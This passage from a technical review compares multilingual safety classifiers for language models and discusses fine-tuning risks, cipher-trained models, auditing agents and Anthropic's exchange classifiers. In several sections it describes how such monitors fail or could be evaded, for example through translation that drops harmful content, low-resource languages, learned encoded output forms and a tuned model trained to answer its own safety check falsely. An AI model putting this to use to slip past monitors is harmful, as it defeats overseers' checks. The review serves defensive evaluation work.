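To find related languages, they translated the MultiJail prompts into all 100 languages with several translation systems. They ran every translation through XLM-R and averaged the results for each language:

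$$v_L = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{1}{T_s}\sum_{t=1}^{T_s} h_{s,t}$$

Here $h_{s,t}$ is the list of numbers that XLM-R produces for token $t$ of prompt $s$, $T_s$ is the number of tokens in that prompt, and $S$ is the number of prompts. Each language is represented by a single point, $v_L$.

A standard algorithm, k-means, then groups the points. It assigns each language to the nearest of $k$ centres, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats this to reduce the total squared distance:

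$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sum_{L \in C_j} \lVert v_L - \mu_j \rVert^2$$

where $\mu_j$ is the centre of cluster $C_j$. Bansal and Mishra chose eight clusters because, they say, the clustering reaches "maximal inertia" there. Inertia is normally the name for this total distance, which is largest with a single cluster, so their reason for choosing eight is unclear.

They selected one or two languages from each cluster, 13 in all: Arabic, Chinese, Czech, English, Filipino, Finnish, German, Hindi, Russian, Spanish, Swahili, Tamil and Vietnamese. They call these high-resource languages, although Yang and colleagues classify Swahili as low-resource. Machine-translating the Aegis 2.0 training set into each language produced about 390,000 samples.

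The table shows F1 scores for the larger, 560-million-parameter version of CREST in English and in 11 languages that its safety training did not include.

| Language | Average of six tests | Aegis 2.0 | JBB-Behaviors |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 86.3 | 85.2 | 78.1 |
| Javanese | 86.3 | 82.2 | 74.9 |
| Slovenian | 86.3 | 84.4 | 74.4 |
| Galician | 86.1 | 83.7 | 77.9 |
| Marathi | 85.6 | 82.6 | 73.4 |
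| Georgian | 85.0 | 82.6 | 74.2 |
| Thai | 84.7 | 79.8 | 68.6 |
| Sinhala | 84.1 | 82.4 | 72.7 |
| Afrikaans | 84.0 | 80.2 | 75.0 |
| Hausa | 83.9 | 78.3 | 71.5 |
| Pashto | 83.7 | 80.5 | 73.7 |
| Icelandic | 82.6 | 78.0 | 74.4 |

CREST's average score is only 2.5 points lower in Hausa than in English, but three of the six tests (HarmBench, StrongREJECT and RedTeam-2K) contain only harmful prompts, so false alarms can't lower its scores on them. On RedTeam-2K, CREST scores 82.8 in English, 87.6 in Hausa and 88.4 in Thai. On the two tests in the table that include harmless items, it scores lower in Hausa and Thai than in English. This pattern suggests that CREST flags both harmful and harmless content more often in Hausa and Thai.

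The gap in Hausa is therefore closer to 7 points, the difference on each of those two tests. JBB-Behaviors has equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, so a guard that flagged every request would have an F1 of 67, only slightly below CREST's score in Thai.

To measure transfer within a cluster, Bansal and Mishra trained separate models on Hindi, Kannada and Sindhi and tested each on 15 languages in the Indic cluster. Their average scores were 85.6, 84.8 and 78.0, respectively. Training in the target language helped very little. In Assamese, a model trained on Assamese scored 84.7, compared with 83.9 for the Hindi model. In Sindhi, the Hindi model scored slightly higher than the Sindhi model (86.1 compared with 85.6). The Assamese and Sindhi training data was machine-translated, so examples originally written in those languages might help more.

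They also compared transfer between two clusters, using six languages from each:

| Training data | Indic languages | East and Southeast Asian languages |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 86.3 | 85.1 |
| Chinese | 82.7 | 85.8 |
| Hindi and Chinese | 87.6 | 87.4 |

Training on a language from the same cluster adds 3.6 points in the Indic languages but less than a point in the East and Southeast Asian ones. Training on both languages works best in both clusters. These results support training on a varied set of languages but are weak evidence for this particular clustering. A more direct test would compare the 13 chosen languages with several random sets of 13.

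Covering more languages lowers CREST's English scores only slightly. Bansal and Mishra report that CREST has the best average among small guards, but their average for CREST includes CSRT, the set of mixed-language prompts. On the six English tests alone, CREST averages 86.4, compared with 87.3 for the smallest PolyGuard and 86.9 for WalledGuard, which supports only English.

### Local examples written by language models

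CREST's training data still describes the harms in an American dataset. For *SEA-Guard*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026) had language models write new examples about Southeast Asian food, festivals, politics and other subjects, in Burmese, English, Indonesian, Malay, Tagalog, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese. Local knowledge matters because what is appropriate can differ even between neighbouring countries. For example, a bathing ritual takes place at the start of the Songkran festival in Myanmar but at the end in Thailand.

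The system first chooses a subject, a country, a type of prompt and the intended label, giving priority to combinations with few examples. One model turns these choices into detailed guidelines, like those for human annotators. A second model, built for the region, uses the guidelines, a language and a persona (the age, sex and country of an imagined user) to write a prompt. That model and three others write the responses.

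Labelling is the most expensive step. A model reasons about each item ten times and each time picks one of five levels, from safe (0) through sensitive (0.5) to harmful (1), with two levels in between. The system averages the results:

$$h = \sum_{c} s_c\, p_c$$

where $s_c$ is the severity of level $c$ and $p_c$ is the share of the ten attempts that chose it. An average below 0.33 counts as safe and one above 0.66 as harmful. If four attempts said 0.5, four said 0.75 and two said 1, the average would be 0.7. The item would count as harmful, although only two attempts had called it fully harmful.

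The researchers used the same method to check whether each prompt fits the intended culture, subject and use. They then removed samples that a simple word-counting classifier could confidently label, because models learn shortcuts from them, such as treating questions as safe and commands as harmful. This reduced the data from a million samples per language to 870,000.

Thirty-two native speakers checked 100 samples each. They rated 79.5% as good and found that another 12.3% had correct labels but awkward writing. The other 8.2% had poor labels and poor writing, and most of these were in Burmese, where the models sometimes mixed in Thai and English.

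The table shows results on SEA-SafeguardBench, a test of local subjects that some of the same researchers built. It reports the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all thresholds. Random guessing gives a score about equal to the share of harmful items, so these figures aren't comparable with F1.

| Guard | Prompts from real use, English | Prompts from real use, SE Asian | Content requests, English | Content requests, SE Asian | Responses, English | Responses, SE Asian |
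|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 97.4 | 95.6 | 55.4 | 44.1 | 68.0 | 65.2 |
| PolyGuard (Qwen version) | 98.6 | 94.9 | 53.8 | 41.0 | 67.9 | 61.4 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 98.7 | 98.0 | 54.2 | 47.6 | 74.4 | 71.1 |
| ShieldGemma (27B) | 98.0 | 96.0 | 58.7 | 59.4 | 62.8 | 58.2 |
| X-Guard | 97.0 | 86.1 | 42.5 | 35.1 | – | – |
| SEA-Guard (8B) | 99.2 | 98.6 | 61.2 | 59.0 | 74.4 | 71.3 |
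| SEA-Guard (12B) | 99.5 | 99.0 | 59.7 | 61.7 | 75.4 | 73.2 |

Requests for content on local subjects are hard for every guard to classify, even in English, so language can't be the main problem. On these requests in Southeast Asian languages, the 8-billion-parameter SEA-Guard scores 11 points higher than Qwen3Guard but about the same as ShieldGemma, a much larger model. On responses, it matches Qwen3Guard and scores well above ShieldGemma. The gain from local data is therefore substantial but uneven, and SEA-Guard's main advantage is doing well on both requests and responses.

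SEA-Guard also performs well on a translated benchmark from Shan and colleagues, where the 8-billion-parameter version scores 95.6 in Southeast Asian languages, compared with 94.4 for Qwen3Guard. It scores slightly lower than Qwen3Guard on general English responses (90.7 versus 92.0). Adding general safety data should improve the English score, but in preliminary experiments it lowered performance on local subjects.

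Tasawong and colleagues say they left out Khmer and Lao because no benchmarks exist for them. Shan and colleagues' SEALSBench covers both, so testing on it could have shown how well local training transfers to neighbouring languages.

### Matched pairs from a written constitution

HaloGuard's developers started with rules instead of existing examples. Their "constitution" has 29 policies on harmful content and 17 on harmless content, divided into 2,940 narrow subcategories. For each harmful subcategory, language models write a harmful prompt and a harmless one on the same subject with similar vocabulary. For example, an arsonist and a fire investigator might both ask about accelerants, so the classifier must learn to recognise the person's purpose.

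A guard trained only on English missed far more harmful prompts when they were translated into other languages. The developers then trained an early multilingual version, but they had translated only the harmful prompts in its training data. It learned to treat text in a non-Latin script as probably unsafe, and it flagged a Chinese sentence about nice weather with near certainty. The developers now translate both the harmful and the harmless prompt in each pair.

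The released version covers 46 languages, including Hausa, Swahili, Yoruba and Amharic. Different models translate different groups of languages, and each first describes the tone of the original so that slang doesn't turn into formal prose. Filters remove refusals and repetitive nonsense, which one model produced in more than 27% of its Yoruba output. A second model checks that harmful prompts are still harmful after translation.

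That last check failed in Amharic. In a pilot, the checking model rejected 29 of 30 harmful translations that manual review and another filter had found accurate. The developers therefore turned it off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba. This was reasonable, but it means the languages with the weakest translation also have the weakest quality control.

Adding so many languages initially lowered the guard's recall in English, because harmless translations made up most of the data. The developers fixed this by limiting how many samples each non-English language could contribute per subcategory and by keeping all the basic English examples. English now accounts for 37.3% of the data, and the seven African languages together for 8.4%, or about 15,000 samples per language on average. That is probably much more than Qwen3Guard has for any of them.

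*HaloGuard 1.0* gives a breakdown in which harmful prompts make up 45% of the English samples, 36% of the African-language ones and only 25% of the Chinese, Japanese and Korean ones. This contradicts its claim that each language has about as many harmful samples as safe ones. The guard could still learn that text in some scripts is more likely to be safe, which would raise its miss rate in those languages.

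On English benchmarks, the 4-billion-parameter model misses 7.7% of harmful prompts, compared with 9.5% for the 0.8-billion-parameter model. The smaller model flags 4.3% of harmless prompts. For the larger one, the paper reports 3.5% in its abstract and 4.7% in its results. These rates may vary between languages. Their successor, HaloGuard 2.0, misses a much larger share of harmful responses in Hindi than in English, even though Hindi is one of the 46 languages in the first version's training data.

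### Translating every message before judging it

*X-Guard* (Upadhayay and Behzadan, 2025) translates non-English messages into English before classifying them, which avoids almost all multilingual safety training. The system detects a message's language, then sends English text straight to a 3-billion-parameter judge and text in any other language to a translation model first. It translates messages that switch between languages piece by piece. The judge then writes a short assessment of the English text, followed by a label and the category of harm.

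The researchers trained the judge on about 100,000 English examples, counting an example as unsafe if at least two of several models labelled it unsafe. To build the translator, they used Google to translate about 39,000 English responses into 132 languages, then fine-tuned mBART-50 on the results. mBART-50 could originally translate about 50 languages into English, but they suspected it had been trained on little harmful text and might translate it badly.

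Fine-tuning raised BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with a reference translation, from 22.6 to 39.7 in the languages mBART-50 already covered. In the new languages it rose from 3.6 to 19.1, which is still low.

The researchers tested the whole system on 500 English responses and their translations into the other languages:

| | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97.2% | 70.4% |
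| Miss rate | 4% | 35% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 23% |

The judge receives English in both cases, so translation probably accounts for nearly all of the drop. Google may have introduced some of the translation errors when it created the test items, before X-Guard's own translator received them.

One mistranslated word can change the judge's verdict. If the translator turns a Hindi request about picking a lock into "How do I open the lock?", the judge correctly labels the English sentence safe. It can't detect the error because it never receives the Hindi, and its written assessment will be sensible but about the wrong sentence. A literal translation of harmless slang could also cause a false alarm.

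A simple model gives an idea of how often this happens. Suppose a share $e$ of harmful responses become completely harmless in translation, while the rest keep their meaning. The judge flags 96% of harmful English responses and 1% of harmless ones, so its recall would be

$$0.96(1 - e) + 0.01e$$

A recall of 65% implies that $e$ is about 0.33, so about a third of the harmful responses would no longer be harmful. This is a rough estimate, because other responses are likely to have lost only part of their harm.

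Accuracy can also be low in widely used languages. X-Guard's accuracy is 85.0% in Hindi but 70.4% in French, while Llama Guard 3 reaches 72.8% in Hindi and 87.2% in French. Upadhayay and Behzadan trace X-Guard's low scores in several languages to specific translation failures and describe it as a proof of concept.

X-Guard's approach of translating text piece by piece is more promising for text that mixes languages. On 100 prompts that placed a question in one language between questions in others, it was 83% accurate, compared with 62% for Llama Guard 3.

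### Cost, speed and translation errors

| Guard | Parameters | Safety training samples | Languages in those samples | Role of translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard | 0.5 to 8 billion | 1.91 million | 17 | Most training data |
| Nemotron Safety Guard v3 | 8 billion | 339,000 | 9 | Most training data |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6 to 8 billion | 1.19 million | Probably about 17 | Part of the training data |
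| CREST | 0.28 or 0.56 billion | About 390,000 | 13 | Most training data |
| SEA-Guard | 4 to 12 billion | 870,000 per language | 8 | None |
| HaloGuard 1.0 | 0.8 or 4 billion | 1.23 million | 46 | Most training data |
| X-Guard | 3.7 billion | About 100,000 | English only | Every non-English message |

A translation error does less damage in training than at run time. In training, it is one bad example among hundreds of thousands, and the developer has time to filter it out. In X-Guard, which translates at run time, it can lead directly to a wrong verdict, and the same mistake will recur whenever someone uses the same phrase.

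X-Guard is also likely to be slow for its size, because it translates the message and writes several sentences before giving a label. CREST needs only one pass through a small encoder. Bansal and Mishra say it is more than ten times as fast as large guards, which is plausible. However, they have released only the smaller version, which averages 79.1 in Hausa, compared with 83.9 for the larger one.

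SEA-Guard runs no slower than other guards of its size, but producing its data takes a lot of computation. Labelling and checking a prompt and its response takes about 50 reasoning attempts, so a million pairs require about 50 million attempts. HaloGuard's training run takes little computation by comparison. The smaller version trains in 8 hours on two high-end chips, though this excludes generating and translating its data.

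Adding a language to X-Guard requires only ordinary translation pairs, with no new safety labels. It also can't make the guard worse in English, because English text skips the translator.

### Results outside the developers' own tests

On its own benchmark, PolyGuard easily beats Llama Guard 3, but its results on SEA-SafeguardBench are mixed. It does well on prompts from real use in Southeast Asian languages, most of which are not in its training data. However, it does worse than Llama Guard 3 on requests for content about local subjects.

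PolyGuard may also have lost accuracy on English responses. A natural comparison is WildGuard, which was trained on the English originals of PolyGuard's translated data. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives average scores of 74.0 for PolyGuard and 79.9 for WildGuard on seven sets of English responses. PolyGuard is ahead on the test portion of WildGuardMix but far behind on XSTest, which includes harmless content that sounds dangerous (63.4 compared to 94.7). The extra languages may not be responsible, because the two guards have different base models and PolyGuard's training labels lean towards "unsafe", which would also cause false alarms on XSTest.

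The claim that Nemotron Safety Guard v3 works in unseen languages looks weaker on *UbuntuGuard*, which lists the model as CultureGuard. Its training data includes none of UbuntuGuard's ten African languages, and on dialogues in those languages it scored only slightly better than a guard that flagged everything would.

HaloGuard 1.0's results come from public benchmarks, but its biggest leads are on ToxicChat and the WildGuardMix test set, and its developers modeled their own prompts on the training sets of both. Some rivals also trained on WildGuardMix, so the comparison isn't entirely unfair. The developers also used the training set of the original Aegis benchmark, but HaloGuard trails Qwen3Guard by more than 3 points on that benchmark's test set.

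X-Guard's high English accuracy doesn't carry over to harder prompts. The researchers built its test set from responses much like those in its training data and used the same panel of models to label both. On SEA-SafeguardBench's content requests, X-Guard has the lowest score in the table even in English, so better translation alone would not fix the problem.

CREST also does worse on text that wasn't translated from English. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, a dataset with region-specific safety labels, the larger version has an F1 of 56.8 and the smaller one 69.4. DuoGuard scores 76.6, although CREST beats it by a clear margin on most of the English tests.

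## Output languages and formats learned through fine-tuning

A classifier trained on many languages is less accurate in some than in others. This may hardly matter for a general chatbot, because few conversations take place in the languages the classifier handles badly. But if a customer fine-tunes a model to answer in one of those languages, all of that customer's traffic will be in a language the classifier handles badly.

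### When a rare form becomes the normal output

In an invented example, a classifier misses 5% of harmful responses in English and 30% in Hausa, and 0.5% of a general-purpose model's harmful responses are in Hausa. The overall miss rate is a weighted average:

$$m = \sum_f w_f\, m_f$$

where $w_f$ is the share of harmful responses in form $f$ and $m_f$ is the miss rate for that form. Here it comes to 5.1%. When the health charity tunes the model to answer only in Hausa, the miss rate for its users becomes 30%, although the classifier is exactly the same as before.

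The provider could easily overlook this. If the charity's model produced one in a thousand of the service's harmful responses, the overall miss rate would rise from 5.13% to 5.15%. The provider would notice the problem only if it measured each tuned model separately.

Aliev and colleagues found that tuning can also make harmful responses more common. If the charity's tuning raised the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer from 5% to 20%, and the classifier's miss rate rose from 5% to 30%, harmful answers would reach the user for 6% of harmful prompts, up from 0.25%.

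An honest customer is more likely to notice the false alarms. If the classifier wrongly flags 10% of harmless Hausa text, most users of a general chatbot will never find out, but the charity's users will lose one reply in ten. A customer who tunes an agent to write shell commands could have the same problem, because several guards raise far more false alarms on shell commands.

Direct evidence on harmless fine-tuning in low-resource languages is limited. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-4.1 on a harmless dataset in Kashmiri, a language of northern India and Pakistan. The tuned model occasionally answered harmful requests, though its answers were not particularly helpful or coherent. This is only one model, but it suggests that fine-tuning in a low-resource language may make a customer depend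 more on the classifier while making the text harder for the classifier to judge.

### Languages that the filters cover

Major cloud providers publish lists of the languages their filters cover. The European cloud edition of AWS's *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* separates languages for which AWS has tuned and tested its filters from those in which it has only tested them. Microsoft still lists the same eight languages. Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes* list nine languages in which Google has tested Model Armor, its service for screening prompts and responses.

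| Filter | Tuned and tested | Tested only | Hausa |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS content filters, Standard tier | 17 | 67 | Not listed |
| AWS denied topics, Standard tier | 17 | 83 | Tested only |
| AWS content filters and denied topics, Classic tier | 3 | 0 | Not listed |
| Microsoft's main text filters | 8 | – | Not listed |
| Google Cloud's Model Armor | – | 9 | Not listed |

(AWS counts some languages more than once, because it lists different scripts separately.)

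Google, like Microsoft, warns that quality may vary in other languages. AWS states that guardrails are "ineffective" in languages it doesn't support, so the charity can't rely on Bedrock's content filters. It could ban particular topics in Hausa, such as advice to stop taking prescribed medicine, but it would have to think of each dangerous subject in advance. The lists also have no entry for Urdu in Latin letters, although denied topics cover Hindi in Latin letters.

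Even a listed language may have poor detection, and AWS gives no detection rates with its list. Bedrock Guardrails scored close to zero in Chinese on RabakBench, though AWS now lists simplified Chinese as tuned and tested. The score might be low because the test used the Classic tier, which covers only English, French and Spanish. The content filters would give almost no protection to a customer who fine-tunes a model in Chinese but stays on that tier.

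These documents list the languages the filters support but give no such list for training data. OpenAI's service accepted Egler and colleagues' Kashmiri dataset, although Kashmiri is missing from every list in the table. When a customer uploads training data, a provider could detect its language and compare it with the filter's list. This check would be cheap and would warn the charity before it paid for any training.

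### Monitors for unfamiliar formats

Researchers have also deliberately trained models to answer in forms that deployed classifiers did not flag. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra, Mahfoud and colleagues, 2025) introduced CIFR, a benchmark for comparing defences.

CIFR contains seven harmful fine-tunes and six harmless ones. The harmless ones cover general question answering, facts about proteins, and answers in the style of a stronger model. CIFR also includes 57 harmless fine-tunes, one for each subject in MMLU, a general-knowledge exam for language models. All experiments use the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

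For each harmlessly tuned model, a monitor has to allow ordinary requests that fit the model's purpose and flag harmful requests in plain text. For each harmfully tuned model, it has to flag harmful requests in the form the model has learned. The researchers kept three of the seven forms out of the training data for their own monitor, a probe that reads the tuned model's activations. The table shows the share of harmful requests in those three forms that each monitor flagged.

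| Monitor | Form A | Form B | Form C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tuned model, checking its own input | 99.7% | 88.5% | 99.7% |
| A separate Claude model | 100% | 80.7% | 100% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Activation probe | 96.8% | 99.3% | 99.5% |

Forms A and B resemble ones in the probe's training data, and form C belongs to a different family. The probe is the most consistent of the four methods, although its 96.8% on form A is below the "over 99%" in the paper's abstract. The Claude monitor's results vary far more, and it flagged only 45.8% of harmful requests in one of the four other forms. Asking the tuned model to check itself works better than might be expected, but a customer could train the model to give the wrong answer.

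It is much less clear whether these monitors detect harm or only unusual text. CIFR contains no harmless requests in the seven learned forms, because Youstra and colleagues did not define what would count as harmless use of a harmfully tuned model. A monitor that blocked all text in those forms would therefore score 100% in every column of the table, with no penalty for false alarms. The researchers also instructed the Claude monitor and the self-checking model to reject encoded messages.

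The same doubt applies to the probe. When the researchers trained it only on plain text, it generalised poorly to the learned forms, but adding one family of these forms to the training data improved it dramatically. The researchers interpret this as the probe learning to recognise harm regardless of form. That may be right, but the probe could instead have learned that unusual text is usually harmful, which was true of CIFR.

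CIFR is therefore good evidence that some monitors can catch harmful requests that an ordinary filter misses, but it can't establish that those monitors would avoid flagging the charity. Including harmless fine-tuned models should make a monitor less likely to flag specialised subjects, such as proteins, but the researchers did not choose any of these models to teach an unusual output format. A fairer test would add models fine-tuned for honest purposes on Hausa, JSON or a company's own notation, with harmful and harmless requests in each. Youstra and colleagues also did not test whether customers could evade the probe by adapting their training.

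### Audits before release

A provider can also inspect a tuned model before anyone uses it. Egler and colleagues used an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 to do this. The agent can read the training data, ask the original and tuned models the same question, run code, and run a standard set of 330 harmful prompts. It then rates the risk from 0 to 10, and the provider rejects or reviews any model that scores above a chosen threshold.

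The agent's main advantage over a fixed test is that it can adapt its questions to what a model would learn from the customer's data. Many of the harmful models in the study gave fairly safe answers to standard prompts, so a test that ignored the training data would have passed them.

The researchers had the agent audit eight harmful fine-tuned models and five harmless ones, 20 times each with each set of tools. The table shows the share of audits of harmful models that raised an alarm, at three false-alarm rates.

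| Tools | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Questions and training data | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Questions, training data and adapted harmful prompts | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All of the tools the agent was offered in the final set-up | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |
| Ten audits with questions and training data, then an eleventh that reviews them | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |

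The main result is a detection rate of 56.2% with 1% false alarms, but the false alarm rate is very rough because it reflects a single false alarm in 100 audits, 20 for each of five harmless models. Raising the threshold enough to eliminate that false alarm cuts detection to 6.2%. The combined audits in the last row look more dependable because they detect almost half of the harmful fine-tuned models with no false alarms.

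Even a 1% false-alarm rate would be a burden if harmful customers are rare. Suppose that five of 1,000 fine-tuning jobs are harmful. An auditor with the reported detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate would catch about three of the five and flag about ten honest customers. Most of these 13 alarms would be false, so the provider should have people review each flagged job instead of rejecting it automatically.

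Price is unlikely to be the main obstacle. An audit using questions and training data costs about $1, while the researchers' fine-tuning runs cost $120 on average. The $1 figure doesn't apply to the headline result, which used more tools. Ten of the $1 audits would cost about $10 plus the final review, still a small part of the price of a fine-tuning run.

Some high risk scores for harmless fine-tunes were partly justified. The Kashmiri model sometimes failed to refuse, so an auditor that reported this was correct, even though the customer had done nothing wrong. The agent also gave high scores to a model fine-tuned on protein data, because it classified the model's output as false medical information. An honest customer with an unusual language or subject may therefore face more scrutiny than one who fine-tunes a model to write English marketing copy. Egler and colleagues tested only one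 model in a rare language, so it is uncertain how often this would happen.

An audit assesses the tuned model, so a good result provides little information about the classifier. The charity's model could pass an audit and still occasionally give a dangerous answer in Hausa that the classifier can't detect.

### Reading the response with its prompt

A classifier that receives only the response can't reliably detect harm when a response's meaning depends on the user's question. For example, `{"dose": "500 mg"}` is ordinary advice if the user asked about paracetamol for an adult, but dangerous if they asked about a newborn.

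Anthropic's first system of this kind had one classifier for prompts and another that judged responses without the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that testers obtained harmful answers that looked innocent on their own. Anthropic therefore switched to an exchange classifier, which judges the prompt first, then keeps judging the response in the context of the prompt as the model writes it.

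Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in the older system in 695,000 attempts and two in the exchange classifier in 226,000, about half the rate per attempt. With so few weaknesses, chance could account for the difference. At the older system's rate, testers would have found about four on average in 226,000 attempts.

The exchange classifier also cost 50% more to run and used a larger model to read responses than the older system did, which may account for part of any improvement. Still, the reason for the change is convincing, because a classifier that reads only the response cannot recover information that is present only in the prompt.

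To lower the cost, Cunningham and colleagues split the work into two stages:

1. A probe reads the activations of the protected model during every exchange. This costs almost nothing, because the model has already computed them.
2. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate exchange classifier, built from Claude Haiku 4.5, judges the conversation. The system combines the two scores to reach a verdict.

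In a trial on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system refused 0.05% of queries. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the system, in about 198,000 attempts, and found one serious weakness. None found a method that produced detailed answers to all eight target questions.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. But when Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the older system, its refusal rate was only 0.073%, so much of the improvement probably came from changes other than the new design. Two of their intermediate systems had rates below 0.04%.

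These results may not carry over to tuned models. The protected models were Claude Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, and Cunningham and colleagues report no test on a customer-tuned model. The attacks also concerned only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while the charity has to worry about bad medical advice.

The two-stage design has a particular weakness here, because tuning changes the activations that the probe reads. If the probe escalates a share $p_1$ of harmful exchanges and the second stage then flags a share $p_2$ of those, the system's recall is

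$$\text{recall} = p_1 \times p_2$$

With invented values of 0.98 for $p_1$ and 0.95 for the second stage, recall is 93%. If tuning lowered $p_1$ to 0.60, recall would fall to 57%, even if the second stage stayed as accurate.

The probe in CIFR kept working across many tuned versions of one model, which is somewhat encouraging. But Youstra and colleagues trained it on activations from several tuned models, whereas Anthropic's probe for Sonnet 4.5 uses that model's activations. A provider could train its probe on activations from tuned models too, or send all of a tuned model's exchanges directly to the second stage. At the escalation rate in the December trial, sending every exchange would mean about 18 times as many calls to the second-stage classifier, which uses more compute.

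An exchange classifier is also most useful when it can interpret at least one side of the conversation. If people write to the charity's model in English and it answers in Hausa, the prompt supplies much of the context. If both sides are in Hausa, the classifier gets more text but may be able to interpret little of it.

### A proposed release check

Providers could find these gaps by testing the classifier on each tuned model's output. The check below is a proposal, and all of its numbers are invented. It would complement Microsoft's existing safety evaluation of tuned models, which tests the models' behaviour.

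1. **Sample the outputs.** The provider sends the tuned model some prompts typical of the customer's use and some harmful ones, all in the language and format that users will write in. It needs the harmful prompts because a random sample of ordinary traffic might contain no harmful answers at all.
2. **Convert each output to plain English.** A parser or fixed template is enough for the furniture retailer's JSON. For Hausa, the provider needs a translator, and preferably two different ones to expose translation errors.
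3. **Run the classifier on both versions.** Everything else, including the prompt, stays the same. The provider also runs the original text twice, to find out how often the verdict changes by chance.
4. **Ask people to settle the differences.** Hausa speakers read every output that received two different verdicts, and a sample of those that received the same one.

The charity's model might give these results for 400 outputs:

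| | English version flagged | English version passed |
|---|---|---|
| **Hausa original flagged** | 60 | 12 |
| **Hausa original passed** | 48 | 280 |

The 48 outputs in the lower left matter most because the classifier flagged them only after translation. The Hausa speakers find 40 of them harmful and find that the translator made the other eight sound worse than they were. Of the 12 in the upper right, three are harmful, but the translation removed the harmful content. Reviewers also read all 60 outputs that the classifier flagged both before and after translation and find 57 harmful.

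The classifier may have missed harm in both languages, so the reviewers also read 70 of the 280 outputs that passed twice. They find one harmful output, which suggests about four among the 280. The sample therefore contains about 104 harmful outputs and 296 harmless ones.

| What the classifier checks | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hausa original | 58% | 4% |
| English translation | 93% | 4% |
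| Both, blocking if either is flagged | 96% | 7% |

Here translation solves most of the problem, and the provider could release the model with a translator that runs before the classifier. Checking both the original and the translation catches three more harmful outputs but also blocks nine more harmless ones. The recall figures are uncertain, because finding one harmful answer in a sample of 70 is consistent with there being 20 or more among the 280. That would lower recall on the Hausa originals to about 50%.

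If recall were low in both languages, the translator might be dropping the harmful content, or the classifier's policy might not cover bad medical advice. The Hausa speakers could find out which by reading the translations. If the classifier did equally well on both versions, translation would only add cost and delay.

The check can't reveal behaviour that the sampled prompts never trigger, so a provider should choose some of the prompts based on what an auditing agent finds in the training data. The result also goes out of date whenever the provider updates the classifier or the customer tunes the model again.

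### Output that the classifier can't read

Some output will still fail to convert even after a careful check. A parser may fail on a malformed record, or a user may get the charity's model to write in a dialect that its translator can't handle. The provider then has to block the output, escalate it or let it through.

In another invented example, a tuned model writes 10,000 replies a day. The system can't convert 200 of them, and two of those are harmful.

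| Action | Result per day | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Block | 198 harmless replies lost | Users go without answers, and the customer may leave |
| Escalate to people | 200 replies to review | Ten hours of work at three minutes each, plus the delay |
| Allow | Two harmful replies delivered | Harm to users, and an open route for anyone who wants to evade the classifier |

Blocking makes sense when unreadable output is rare and the customer can fix the cause. The retailer's model is supposed to return a few known fields, so a reply that doesn't parse is probably useless to the shop. Blocking it also gives the retailer a reason to correct its training data. But if the classifier can't read Hausa, blocking shuts down the charity's whole service. The provider should check whether the classifier can read the output language before accepting the tuning job.

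Escalating to a stronger model only helps if that model can read the text. In CIFR, the separate Claude model still missed about a fifth of harmful requests in form B. Human reviewers are slower than a model, which is a problem in a live conversation, and they are hard to find in many languages. In the charity's case, they would also be reading private messages about people's health.

Allowing unreadable output is easiest to defend when the worst likely outcome is mild, such as a rude product description. The provider could keep a sample of the output for later review and suspend the model if reviewers find serious harm. If the output might contain instructions for weapons, even one missed answer may be unacceptable, so the provider should block the output or hold it for review.

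A provider could also use the prompt to decide whether to release an unreadable answer. The system could allow one if the user asked in English when a shop opens, since the answer is unlikely to be dangerous, but hold it back if the user asked about mixing medicines. This would avoid blocking many harmless replies, but it works only if the prompt is readable and the tuned model answers the question it received. A deliberately tuned model might answer a different question, so the provider should offer this exception only to models that have passed an audit.
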